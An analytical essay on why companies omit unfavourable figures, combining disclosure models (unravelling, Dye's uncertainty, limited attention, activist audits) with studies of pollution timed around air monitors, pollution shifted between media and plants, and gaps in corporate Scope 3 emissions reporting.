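Suppose one gas producer spills wastewater rarely, one sometimes and one often. Investors would value them at 90, 60 and 30 if they knew which was which. If all three keep quiet, investors cannot tell them apart and value each at the average, 60. The cleanest producer therefore publishes its spill record, and its value rises to 90. Investors now value each of the two silent producers at 45, so the middle one publishes too and its value rises to 60. The dirtiest producer is then worth 30 whether or not it publishes, because investors can infer from its silence that it spills often.

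For this to work, investors must know that each producer has the figure, notice that it is missing and work out why.

### Where the unravelling stops

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In the model, outsiders are unsure whether the manager has any information, so a manager who stays silent may have nothing to disclose.

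Suppose there are many producers, split equally among the three types, and half of each type have never counted their spills. Among silent producers, three have no figure for every one that is hiding a bad figure. Those with no figure are worth 60 on average, and those hiding one are worth 30, so investors value a silent producer at (3 × 60 + 30)/4 = 52.5. A dirty producer gains 22.5 by hiding its figure, while a middle one still prefers to publish and get 60. If nine in ten producers counted their spills, investors would value a silent producer at only 37.5.

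Dye's argument also gives a company a reason not to measure its own performance, since a producer that has never counted its spills has no bad count to hide. Lyon and Maxwell cite research finding that many American companies declined to adopt ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information about their performance. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company chose not to measure or lacked the staff to do so.

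Unravelling also stops if readers do not notice that a figure is missing. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, assumed that only some of the audience take in a published figure, that fewer still draw the right conclusion from a missing one, and that the rest keep their original opinion. They based the difference on psychological evidence that people are influenced more by what happens than by what does not.

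Suppose that 80 percent of investors in the three-producer example take in a published spill count, but only 20 percent work out what a missing one implies. If the dirty producer publishes, its average valuation is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36. If it stays silent while the other two publish, the average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60 = 54, so silence is the better choice. If 80 percent worked out what the missing count implied, silence would also give 36 and the producer would gain nothing from it. Inattention therefore protects an omission only if investors overlook missing figures more often than published ones.

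Before a US labelling rule took effect in 1994, for example, only some salad dressings stated their fat content, and most of those were low-fat. Once all of them had to state it, the fattier dressings lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, they would have learned little from the labels.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory with 324 people, who played a game 45 times. A computer gave one player a number from 1 to 5. That player could show it to a partner or withhold it, but could not misstate it. The partner then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher guess. In theory, players should show every number above 1. They showed 4s and 5s about 95 percent of the time but 2s only 44.5 percent of the time.

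Hiding a 2 made sense, because partners who received no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when they saw no number. In another version, where players learned the true number after every round, the average guess after silence was 1.9, and players eventually settled into full disclosure. Showing players a summary of everyone's choices late in the session instead did not lead to full disclosure. A company's readers rarely learn what number it left out on a measure that nobody follows, so they are more like the players without feedback.

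One criticism of models like the 2004 one by Hirshleifer and colleagues is that they assume inattention instead of explaining it. *Costly information processing* (2025), a set of lecture slides, makes this point about an earlier model by Hirshleifer and Teoh. The 2004 paper partly answers it with a version in which readers decide in advance how to divide their attention. In that version, some companies still stay silent if readers choose to give less attention to missing figures than to reported ones.

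Milgrom also showed that selective disclosure can occur even when nobody is naive. If the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. But in this model the salesman chooses which facts to report. When campaigners choose to follow methane, a producer cannot satisfy them with its best figures on something else.

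### How scrutiny of one measure could make another easier to hide

People have limited time and can take in only so much, which explains why a company can hide a figure. For limited attention to explain displacement as well, scrutiny of one measure must make omissions elsewhere safer. If journalists begin to follow methane closely, they will have less time for spills. The company's careful methane report may also persuade them that the company is open in general. They become less likely to notice that the spill table has gone, so the company risks less by removing it.

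Hirshleifer and colleagues modelled competition for attention between two arenas, or subjects on which companies can disclose or stay silent. Each reader can follow only one arena, and a disclosure in one draws readers away from the other. A number from 0 to 1 represents how eye-catching a disclosure is. If that number is 0.5 in both arenas and every quality of record is equally likely, companies in each arena hide the worst 30 percent of possible records. If a regulator then forces full disclosure in one arena, companies in the other hide the worst 33 percent. Even if disclosures are as eye-catching as possible, the share hidden in the other arena rises only from 41 to 50 percent.

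This supports the argument but suggests that the effect may be small. The two arenas in the model also belong to different companies, perhaps in different industries, and what happens in one carries no information about the other. The model alone does not justify extending the result to methane and spills at a single company.

The model does not include the idea that openness on one measure makes a company look open in general. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, wrote that companies that disclose relatively benign impacts create an impression of transparency while masking their true performance. They studied what companies disclosed but did not test what readers concluded from it.

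Finally, the company compares its gain from an omission with its expected loss from exposure. Suppose a producer gains 3 by leaving out its spill table and loses 10 if somebody exposes the omission. If the chance of exposure is 40 percent, the expected loss is 4, so the producer publishes the table. If a methane campaign reduces the chance to 20 percent, the expected loss is 2, so the producer leaves the table out.

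The producer omits the table when the chance of the omission being noticed falls below 30 percent. A fall from 90 to 40 percent would therefore not change its decision. Neither would a fall from 25 to 10 percent, because the producer was already omitting the table, and the campaign would only make that omission safer. The argument predicts displacement only at companies close enough to the threshold for the campaign to push them across it.

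### Objections

Each person's attention is limited, but the number of people watching can grow. Suppose ten people read the producer's reports and each has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing a missing spill table. The chance that at least one notices is about 40 percent. If six of them turn to methane and stop looking at anything else, the chance falls to about 19 percent. But if the campaign also attracts twelve new readers, each with a 2 percent chance of noticing the gap, the chance that someone notices recovers to about 36 percent and the producer publishes the table. One person who notices the omission can tell everyone else, so a few determined readers may matter more than the average reader's attention.

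Different groups also watch different things. In the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, an account of research on companies that understate their environmental progress, Lyon said that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". Landowners living beside the tanks have their own reason to care about spills and will still care when journalists turn to methane.

Attention to one subject does not always reduce attention to another. Hirshleifer and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can draw readers to a few related subjects while slightly distracting them from many distant ones. For example, news about one biotechnology company may interest investors in other biotechnology companies and leave them less time for energy companies. Readers may likewise connect spills with methane, since both come from the same gas field. If so, the company's safest omissions will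 be on subjects that readers do not connect with methane, such as injuries at its offices.

Openness about methane can also make silence on spills look worse. Dye's argument depends on readers being unsure whether the company has the figure. A producer that publishes precise emissions for every valve has shown that it can keep records, so a reader who does notice the missing spill table is less likely to believe that the company didn't count its spills.

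People may also punish a company more for hypocrisy than for a bad record. Lyon and Maxwell contrast BP with Exxon. BP often publicised its work on global warming, and activists denounced it at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. Exxon was loudly sceptical about climate change but attracted less attention from activists. If a reputation for openness raised the producer's loss from exposure from 10 to 16, the expected loss at a 20 percent chance would be 3.2, and the producer would publish the spill table after all.

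One exposed omission may also lead people to look for others. Suppose that a company could leave out three tables, each worth 3 to hide, with a 20 percent chance of exposure and a loss of 10 for each one exposed. If the risks are unrelated, the company gains 9 and expects to lose 6, so it leaves out all three. If discovering one leads readers to the rest, the chance that they find all three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, and the expected loss rises to 14.6. Leaving out two would also have an expected loss greater than the gain, but leaving out one would still be profitable. The risk of a wider search therefore leads the company to hide less, but not to disclose everything.

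The strongest objection is that inattention also reduces the harm a company suffers from publishing a bad figure, and so reduces the gain from hiding it. If the methane campaign halves the number of people who read about spills, the chance of exposure may fall from 40 to 20 percent, but the gain from hiding may also fall by half, from 3 to 1.5. The expected loss from exposure, 2, is then larger than the gain, so the producer still publishes.

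The attention argument therefore works only if readers' alertness to blanks falls faster than their alertness to figures. This happens in the two-arena model. In the example with the value of 0.5, forcing disclosure in one arena cuts the share of readers in the other who see through a blank from 33 to 25 percent, and the share who take in a published figure from 58 to 50 percent. Both shares fall by the same number of points, which is a larger proportion of the smaller share. The model cannot show whether real readers behave this way.

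### When the threat of an audit produces silence

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an activist who audits companies that report only good news may also catch an omission. As in Dye's model, readers are fully attentive but unsure what the manager knows. The activist never audits a company that publishes nothing, because such a company has made no claim that could be hypocritical.

Suppose a success adds 10 to a company's value and a failure adds nothing. Managers have a 50 percent chance of learning how each of their two activities turned out. The activist has a 30 percent chance of catching a selective report and imposing a penalty of 20, so the expected penalty is 6. The table applies the model to two companies whose managers each know of one success and one failure. Outsiders don't know this, but they know how likely each company's activities are to succeed.

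| Chance that an activity succeeds | Value if it publishes only the success, without an activist | Value if it publishes only the success, with an activist | Value if it publishes both | Value if it publishes nothing, with an activist | Best choice with an activist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7 | 12 | 10 | 12.7 | Nothing |
| 20% | 11.1 | 6 | 10 | 2.2 | Both |

Without an activist, both companies would publish only the success. The activist's threat makes this too expensive for either, but they respond differently. Outsiders already think highly of the company with an 80 percent chance of success. They mark it down somewhat for silence, but they know that its manager may simply have nothing to report. Proving a success would add little, and admitting a failure would cost a lot. Outsiders expect little of the company with a 20 percent chance, so it gains from proving its success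 even though it must admit the failure to do so safely. (The values with an activist are less than 6 below those without one because outsiders no longer suspect that a company publishing one success is hiding a failure.)

Silence depends on outsiders' doubt about what the manager knows. If the manager of the first company had a 95 percent chance of learning each outcome, and outsiders knew this, silence would no longer be the company's best choice. In the model, it would publish both results about 91 percent of the time and only the success the rest of the time. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments have a reason to encourage environmental management systems, because managers who have them cannot so easily pass off silence as ignorance. For the same reason, a manager who expects bad news may prefer not to have such a system.

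The displacement claim doesn't describe a company that publishes nothing, since that company hides its good figures too. But campaigners or the law may not let a company drop the figure they follow. Suppose that the first company's success is on methane and that it has to publish that figure, so it can't choose silence. Publishing only the success is worth 16.7 − 6 = 10.7, against 10 for publishing both, so it reports methane and omits the failure. A penalty large enough to deter selective reporting when a company can stay silent may be too small when it has to publish its success.

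Lyon and Maxwell have the activist in their model follow a fixed rule because activists' motives vary and economists have no agreed account of them. An activist who sometimes investigated companies that publish nothing would make silence riskier. The penalty would also be less effective if the chance of a successful audit fell whenever activists were busy with something else, as it might under the attention argument.

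### How the predictions differ from the multitask model

The multitask and attention arguments can both explain why a producer reports methane carefully and publishes nothing on spills. Under the multitask argument, crews stopped counting spills because they were busy with methane, so good and bad results would go missing alike. Under the attention argument, the company expects readers not to notice a missing figure, so it would publish the good results and drop the bad ones. Someone who later obtained independent spill counts could test which explanation fits better by comparing the years the company published with the years it left out.

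The figures might also reappear when interest in methane fades. A company that had hidden them could then publish several past years at once, while one that had never counted its spills could report only new ones. Internal records would show sooner which had happened, but outsiders seldom see them without a lawsuit or an inspection.

Hiring more staff should reduce displacement in the multitask model. In the attention model, it might not affect whether a company discloses a figure it already has. The remedy there would be to make omissions easier to notice, for instance by requiring every company to fill in the same table and mark each figure it leaves out.

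The arguments also differ on which measures are at risk. If effort is the cause, the omitted measures should be those that compete with methane for the same people or equipment. If attention is the cause, they should be those that readers do not connect with methane, even if a separate and fully staffed office compiles them.

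## Pollution that shifts to where nobody measures

If companies move effort towards what outsiders reward, as the multitask model predicts, their conduct should get worse where outsiders do not look. Data for testing this are scarce, because they must cover things that nobody was watching at the time. Pollution is a partial exception. Satellites record the haze over a factory whether or not a regulator is measuring it that day, and many American plants must file yearly figures on the toxic chemicals they release to air, water and land. Economists have used these records to look for pollution that moved to another day, pollutant, plant or owner.

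Pollution has shifted only if it rises when or where nobody is measuring. Suppose a plant runs its filters at full power on Tuesday because an inspector is coming, then goes back to normal on Wednesday. The inspector leaves with a false impression, but no pollution has shifted, because Wednesday is no dirtier than it would have been without the visit. Several of the best-known studies found this pattern.

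### Cleaner air on the days that count

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air, and state and local agencies run the monitors. A county whose readings exceed the limit is designated "nonattainment". The state must then draw up a plan to clean the air there, and local factories face stricter permits, more inspections and requirements to install expensive equipment. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician must fetch and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA let hundreds of sites run only one day in six, which costs about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. It published the calendar of monitored days in advance.

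In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings of haze to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The sites were monitored one day in six. Over time, a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week, so little besides the monitoring should vary with it. Pollution was flat across the unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day. On average, it was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends.

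Zou repeated the comparison in places where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the six-day schedule. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, which mostly kept the six-day schedule but for which there was no legal limit to enforce. At 490 six-day sites that closed during the period, the gap was about 2.1 percent before closure and disappeared afterward.

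When a monitor shut down, pollution rose on the days it would have measured and hardly changed on other days, compared with sites in the same state that stayed open. Someone had been manipulating the measurements by holding pollution down on monitored days, with little sign that they shifted it to other days. People living near a monitor that ran every sixth day may even have breathed slightly cleaner air than they would have without it, though the official record made the air look cleaner than it was.

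The gap averaged 1.6 percent, but it exceeded 7 percent after a month in which a county's fine particle concentration had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. It was close to zero when the county's air had recently been good.

Factories seldom see last month's official readings, but local air agencies do, so Zou looked at what governments were doing. Many issue public warnings that ask people to drive less when bad air is expected. The 6,232 warnings issued from 2004 to 2013 were about 10 percent more likely to begin on monitored days, which implies that the monitoring schedule influenced roughly 100 of them. Large pollution gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which run at about 60 percent of capacity and so have room to rearrange production. Doing the same would be very costly for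 a coal-fired power station that runs around the clock.

Investors can prompt the same behavior as regulators. Wei, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, studied manufacturers listed on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, which requires companies to disclose each investor visit within two trading days. They matched 30,948 visits with daily satellite-based estimates of fine particles at 2,366 sites from 2012 to 2019, and controlled for conditions in the same city on the same day. Pollution began to fall two days before a visit, was lowest on the day itself and then returned to normal. It did not fall during online meetings or at the company's other sites. The factories gave off as much heat as before, so they had apparently kept producing and turned up their pollution controls, which cost money to run.

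Wei and colleagues put the fall in a site's "abnormal" pollution at about 16 percent, but that pollution averaged only 0.09 micrograms per cubic metre, about a hundredth of the current American annual limit. The result shows that managers time their clean-ups, but not by how much the factories' total emissions fell. The effect was larger in polluting industries and, more surprisingly, in companies with strong governance and high valuations. Visits by existing shareholders accounted for nearly all of it, and factories were no cleaner for investors who had signed up to principles for responsible investment than for others. Wei and colleagues think that managers who answer to demanding owners try harder to impress them.

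### Monitors that are off when the air is bad

The EPA Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, studied the American monitors again with newer data. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared estimates of fine particles on days when monitors were running and days when they were off. The results fit poorly with Zou's.

| Monitoring schedule | Extra pollution when the monitor is off: Zou, 2001–2013 | Extra pollution when the monitor is off: EPA Office of Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
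|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant | About 9% |
| Every day | None | About 4% |

The two figures in the bottom row come from different tests. Zou looked for a six-day pattern around daily monitors and found none. The inspector general's staff looked at days when a daily monitor should have been running but wasn't, perhaps because it had broken down or been taken offline.

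The other two rows show a real disagreement, and Zou's method is the more careful. Adding controls for weather, season and location hardly changed Zou's estimate. The inspector general's analysis had a single explanatory variable, whether the monitor was on, which explained at most about half a percent of the variation in pollution. Staff did not remove wildfires from the data. Their pollution estimates also came from a model that drew partly on ground monitors, which have no readings on days when they are off, so some of the gap could be an artefact of how the estimates were made.

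In a separate check of individual sites, 151 of 423 intermittent sites (35.7 percent) had significantly worse air on average when their monitors were off, and only 17 had significantly worse air when they were on. The 609 daily sites showed no sign of a pattern, with 22 significantly worse when off and 24 significantly worse when on. Across both groups, 173 sites had worse air when off, and for 31 of them, allowing for the difference would have put the area over the legal limit.

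The EPA Office of Inspector General wrote that its analyses did not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site, only a risk that the network under-reports pollution. Its one concrete example came from Texas, where the state gave a company near real-time readings from a nearby monitor. According to a news report, the company allegedly used them to time its emissions. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access but withdrew it after a complaint. The EPA responded that its own analyses did not support the inspector general's findings, but it did not share those analyses. It did agree to stop publishing the calendar, in December 2024, and to build a tool for flagging suspicious sites.

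Officials can also avoid recording bad air by switching a monitor off. In September 2013, lane closures at the George Washington Bridge jammed traffic in Fort Lee, New Jersey, for five days. An air monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, and the EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that from 2007 to 2014 the monitor normally captured 88 percent of the required data, but the rate fell by 28 percentage points on days when the city had issued a pollution alert.

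They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. Because the test for any one monitor may rest on only a few alerts, they repeated it with randomly chosen alert dates to see how often chance alone would produce so large a drop. They also used a standard statistical correction to limit the false positives that come from testing so many monitors. Suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already in nonattainment were 64 percent more likely to be suspicious than monitors in other counties in the same state. The EPA lets a monitor miss up to 25 percent of its required readings each quarter, so an agency can skip some bad days without consequence.

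EPA officials suggested an innocent reason for the gaps to Mu and colleagues, which was that local agencies take monitors offline for maintenance so they will be ready for periods of high pollution. Mu and colleagues doubted this because maintenance at those times made the monitors miss the peaks they should have recorded. Whatever the motive, the shutdowns removed readings from the official record without changing the pollution itself. This is the closest example in these studies to an omitted figure, but state and local officials were responsible, and the missing readings belonged to the measure that everybody watches.

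### From one pollutant to another

In 2006 China's central government started to judge local officials on chemical oxygen demand, a measure of river pollution that the American Economic Association describes as a good proxy for organic matter in the water. Until then, officials near a province border had little reason to act, because the dirty water flowed on to their neighbours. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, found that pollution at the borders fell on the targeted criteria, but heavy metals, which the government had not targeted, did not decrease.

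The metals only failed to fall, so this could just as easily be an existing gap as displacement. The same is true of a related finding in UChicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, where local officials enforced water rules on the companies that the central government tracked, while untracked companies continued to pollute.

In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues found that uneven rules along the Yangtze pushed economic activity upstream, where polluters gathered and did more damage to everyone living downstream. They also argue that officials had weak incentives to deal with pollutants outside the target, some of them more harmful than the targeted one.

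Air rules in the United States offer a clearer case of one kind of pollution replacing another. Scrubbers, a common way to clean a chimney's exhaust, spray it with water and chemicals. The dirt ends up in the liquid, which the plant must then dispose of. One power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality emptied the waste into the Allegheny River.

Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, looked for the same behavior across American industry using the Toxic Release Inventory, the EPA's public register of the chemicals that plants release. Gibson compared plants that had come under stricter rules, because a nearby monitor had exceeded the particle limit, with plants that had not. The regulated plants' releases into water rose by 105 percent, and the ratio of their water releases to air releases rose by 177 percent. The rise in water releases is the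 better evidence of displacement, because the ratio would also rise if a plant cut its air releases and left its water releases unchanged.

The register covers hundreds of chemicals, and doubling a small discharge may do little harm. Gibson's 2016 working paper leaves open whether the public ended up worse off. The comparison also assumes that no other change at the regulated plants raised their water releases. Gibson defends this assumption by noting that fixed industrial sources account for only about a quarter of particle emissions, so a county's status depends mostly on other things.

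Earlier studies had looked for this effect and not found it. Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating regulation-induced substitution*, tested whether the Clean Air Act led iron and steel plants to release more to water and land, and found no evidence that it did. Gamper-Rabindran (2009) studied chemical manufacturers' emissions of volatile organic compounds, which are chemicals that evaporate easily, and found no increase in releases elsewhere. Sigman (1996) studied chlorinated solvents and found no shift in response to air rules, although plants did shift when the price of hazardous waste disposal changed.

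In the working paper, Gibson gives two reasons why Greenstone and Gamper-Rabindran could have missed an effect. Both treated every plant in a nonattainment county as regulated. Gibson found that states concentrate on plants near the monitor that recorded the violation and largely leave the rest alone, so a county-wide average mixes plants that had to change with plants that did not. Both also studied year-to-year growth in emissions. A plant that installs a scrubber changes its emissions once, after which their growth rate returns to zero.

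Suppose one plant in five is close enough to a failing monitor for the state to regulate it, and the pollution it releases into water doubles in the first year and then stays level. Averaged over all five plants and five years, releases grow by only about 4 percent a year, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation in factory output.

Gibson's criticisms explain how an effect could have escaped notice in steel or chemicals, but they do not establish that there was one. The difference between industries may be real. Many ways of removing particles from exhaust leave liquid or solid waste, whereas burning fumes turns them into carbon emissions, which a study of water and land would not detect. Applying Gibson's method to the plants that Greenstone and Gamper-Rabindran studied would test their conclusion more fairly than comparing results across industries.

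### From one plant to another

A company with several plants can clean up only the ones that outsiders watch. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which began in 2010, gives economists a good way to check whether companies do this, because it requires disclosure but sets no limit on emissions. Facilities that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year must report their emissions, and the EPA publishes the figures on a searchable map. Power plants had already been filing such data with the Department of Energy in a form that few people used, so for them the program mainly made existing figures easier to see.

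Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, followed about 2,000 American power plants from 2004 to 2018. After a mandatory reporting program began, reporting plants cut their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 percent relative to plants that did not have to report (about 4 to 10 percent in other versions of the estimate). Coal and oil plants in the program were more likely to switch fuels than those outside it. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, puts the cut at 14 percent for plants owned by S&P 500 companies and thinks shareholder pressure is one reason.

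Yang and colleagues then looked at companies as a whole, but found no detectable fall in the average emission rate of those that owned reporting plants. At these companies' smaller plants, which did not have to report, emission rates rose by 25 to 56 percent compared with the small plants of companies outside the program. This is the closest evidence for the displacement claim in the environmental literature, because scrutiny rose at some plants, the same owners' other plants got worse, and there were records from before and after.

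The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest, though. About 93 percent of the company-level observations come from companies with at least one reporting plant, which leaves only about 50 observations for comparison. The 56 percent estimate falls to 25 percent when the analysis compares each company with its own past, and a result that strong would turn up by chance nearly one time in ten if there were no real effect. The company-wide result is also imprecise. In the same kind of comparison, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 24 percent, so the companies may have cut emissions overall without the study detecting it. Yang and colleagues also conclude in a later journal article that the reduction does not hold at company level.

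Plant size also matters. If a plant that emits 15,000 tons a year raises its emission rate by 56 percent and generates the same amount of electricity, it adds 8,400 tons. A plant that emits a million tons and lowers its rate by 7 percent cuts its emissions by 70,000 tons. A small plant can't emit much more without passing 25,000 tons and having to report too. Shifting pollution to small plants could therefore sharply raise the company's average emission rate at those plants while offsetting only part of the reduction at its large ones.

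The program may one day provide a second test, similar to Zou's monitor closures. In September 2025 the EPA's administrator proposed to end the reporting requirement for the vast majority of industries, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Attempt to Eliminate Carbon Emissions Reporting Could Backfire*. If reporting stopped and power plants kept filing their data elsewhere, emission rates at the small plants should fall back, provided that scrutiny of the large plants had raised them.

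Binding rules produce similar leakage. Gibson found that regulating an average plant raised air emissions by 11 percent at unregulated plants belonging to the same company. Gibson's earlier working paper estimated 13 percent, which would cancel 57 percent of a company's reductions. Soliman's *Intrafirm Leakage* studied companies with only some of their plants under American ozone rules. The companies polluted more at unregulated plants and moved plants out of regulated areas, which together cancelled the whole reduction. These responses were strongest among highly productive companies and in industries whose products can be sold far away.

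In these cases, though, the law had made it more expensive to pollute at one plant, so a company had reason to pollute elsewhere even if nobody was watching. These examples show that companies can move pollution easily, but not that being watched would be enough to make them do it.

A company can also improve its environmental record by selling a polluting plant. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that companies under environmental pressure sold such plants to buyers under less pressure that already had supply relationships or joint ventures with them. The plants polluted as much after the sale as before, so the sales neither moved nor reduced the pollution. The sellers then highlighted their environmental policies in calls with investors, received better ratings for environmental and social performance and had lower compliance costs.

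There is some evidence against this shift. Tan, Luo and Su, in *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions*, compared disclosure rules across countries and found that mandatory disclosure lowered emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy, and also along their supply chains. They take this as a sign that companies did not simply improve their own figures by outsourcing polluting work to suppliers. But companies often estimate supply-chain emissions from industry averages, which would not reveal a switch to an unusually dirty supplier.

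### Why pollution moves in some cases and not in others

Whether a plant shifts its pollution depends a lot on how it cleans up. A scrubber captures pollution that the plant must still dispose of, whereas making less waste in the first place leaves nothing extra to dispose of. *Can adoption of pollution prevention techniques reduce pollution substitution?* (2019) found that plants that adopted these techniques cut toxic releases to air and water equally, although they also treated and recycled more of their waste relative to what they released. In the multitask model's terms, a scrubber makes clean air and clean water substitutes, while prevention brings them closer to being complements.

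The other outlet also has to be cheap. Gibson notes that the Toxic Release Inventory data in the study list 689 chemicals, while the Clean Water Act's priority pollutant list has 126, so a plant could often move a chemical into water without breaking any rule. Sigman's findings on solvents also suggest that cost matters, since plants moved their waste when the price of disposal changed. Regulators can close such an outlet by watching air and water together. Gray and Shadbegian (2015) explain in *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance* that the EPA's first rule to do so came in 1998 and covered pulp and paper mills. A 2015 rule on power plants' water discharges dealt specifically with the waste from air-cleaning equipment.

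A company also needs some slack to shift its pollution. Wood-product plants with idle capacity can choose which days to produce more, and a company with small power plants below the reporting threshold can choose which plants to use more. A company with one plant that runs all the time has fewer options. Yang and colleagues argue for reporting rules without a threshold. The case for such rules does not depend on how large the shift among power plants was, because if every plant has to report, a company has no unreported plants to shift pollution to.

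The effect also depends on how much is at stake. Zou found a large gap only where a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and Mu and colleagues found that a monitor was more likely to look suspicious in a county already in nonattainment. An average over all counties or plants will therefore understate the effect in the few that have a reason to act, and a null result for a whole industry is compatible with a large effect in a small part of it.

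Unwatched pollution clearly got worse in fewer of these studies than their titles suggest. It got worse in Gibson's water data and at sister plants under binding rules, and probably at the small power plants. It stayed at its usual level in the studies of monitored days and investor visits. The study of Chinese rivers shows only that pollution from untargeted metals did not improve.

The companies in these studies had little choice about the figures that exposed them, which came from satellite readings or legally required filings. The plants Gibson studied reported their extra water releases in the same public register as their air emissions, and the small power plants' emissions were available in federal data. The companies changed their conduct but, as far as anyone can tell, not their reporting. Satellite readings and compulsory filings cannot show whether the companies would have published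 the same figures in their own reports.

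## What companies leave out of environmental reports

Companies usually decide what goes into their climate reports, so these reports are a better place to look for omissions than compulsory filings. The GHG Protocol, the most widely used framework for such reports, sorts greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from the company's own activities, such as methane leaking from the hypothetical gas producer's valves. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, such as electricity for its pumps. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along its value chain, from making its steel pipes to customers burning its gas.

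Scope 3 has 15 categories, which GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* divides into upstream emissions, from what a company buys, and downstream emissions, from what it sells. Purchased goods, business travel and employees' commuting are upstream, and customers' use of the company's products is downstream. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) cites research finding that Scope 3 makes up more than 80 percent of total emissions in most American and Chinese industries.

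Outsiders who compared companies mostly used Scope 1 and 2 emissions, so Scope 3 was largely unwatched. When Klaaßen and Stoll wrote, the index provider MSCI calculated carbon intensity by dividing a company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions by its sales. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which writes standards for investors, asked for Scope 1 figures in 22 of its 77 industries and did not require Scope 3 figures in any.

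### Missing emissions at technology companies

Klaaßen and Stoll looked for gaps in the climate reports of 56 large technology companies, 22 in software and services and 34 in hardware. They compared each company's own report with its 2019 answers to CDP, an organisation that collects detailed environmental questionnaires from companies.

Half of the companies published lower Scope 3 emissions in their own reports than they gave CDP. Of the 380 figures for individual Scope 3 categories, 15 percent covered less than the GHG Protocol's minimum, for example by counting only direct suppliers. The companies left out another 282 category figures. Thirty percent of the companies gave no figure for purchased goods and services, and 43 percent gave none for the use of their products. These two categories account for most of the missing emissions.

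Klaaßen and Stoll filled the gaps with figures from similar companies. If the typical hardware maker reported 200 grams of emissions from purchased goods for every dollar it spent, for example, a company that spent $1 billion and reported nothing would get an estimate of 200,000 tons. The companies had reported a total of 360 million tons, and this method estimated 751 million. The median company's total quadrupled, and one company's rose 185-fold.

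These estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. Klaaßen and Stoll counted a category as missing unless the company said it had no such emissions, and they rejected the explanation that the emissions were too small to matter. When a company's incomplete figure was already above the typical one, they did not adjust it. Both choices raise the total. On the other hand, they assumed that Scope 1 and 2 figures were complete, which is doubtful. According to E&E News' *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*, a study of 724 large American companies found that they later revised 58 percent of their published emissions estimates, usually upward.

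The most revealing omissions are figures that a company gives to CDP but leaves out of its own report, because the company must already have them. Among the software companies, such figures made up 60 percent of the missing emissions. The multitask argument cannot explain this, since copying a number from one document to another takes almost no effort. The attention argument fits better, because only investors who have signed up with CDP see the full range of answers, while the public sees a score that doesn't state the company's emissions. A good score may make the company's own report look more complete than it is. The omissions could also be innocent, for example if a company finishes its annual report before its Scope 3 estimates are ready.

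The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether attention to Scopes 1 and 2 made reporting on Scope 3 worse. Microsoft, Google and Apple, which had made ambitious climate pledges and presumably drew more attention for them, each had a gap of less than 20 percent. This is some evidence against such an effect, but companies with good data may also be more willing to make pledges.

### Easy categories and important ones

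Business travel and commuting are among the categories companies report most often, according to S&P Global, but they account for only a small share of Scope 3 emissions. Purchased goods and the use of sold products account for far more. This looks like selective disclosure, though the small categories are also easier to measure. A company can work out its flights from expense claims, but it needs data from suppliers to estimate the emissions from its purchases. Klaaßen and Stoll note that only a third of the suppliers in CDP's supply chain programme reported their own Scope 3 emissions.

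The important categories also differ between industries. CDP estimates that customers' use of the products accounts for about 90 percent of total emissions for companies that make capital goods, such as heavy machinery. In cement, most emissions are in Scope 1, so a cement maker that omits all of Scope 3 leaves out a much smaller share. For financial companies, the important category is investments, according to *Current Trends in Scope 3 Disclosure Rates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). Counting reported categories could therefore make a machinery maker that reports ten minor ones look more open than a rival that reports only the use of its products.

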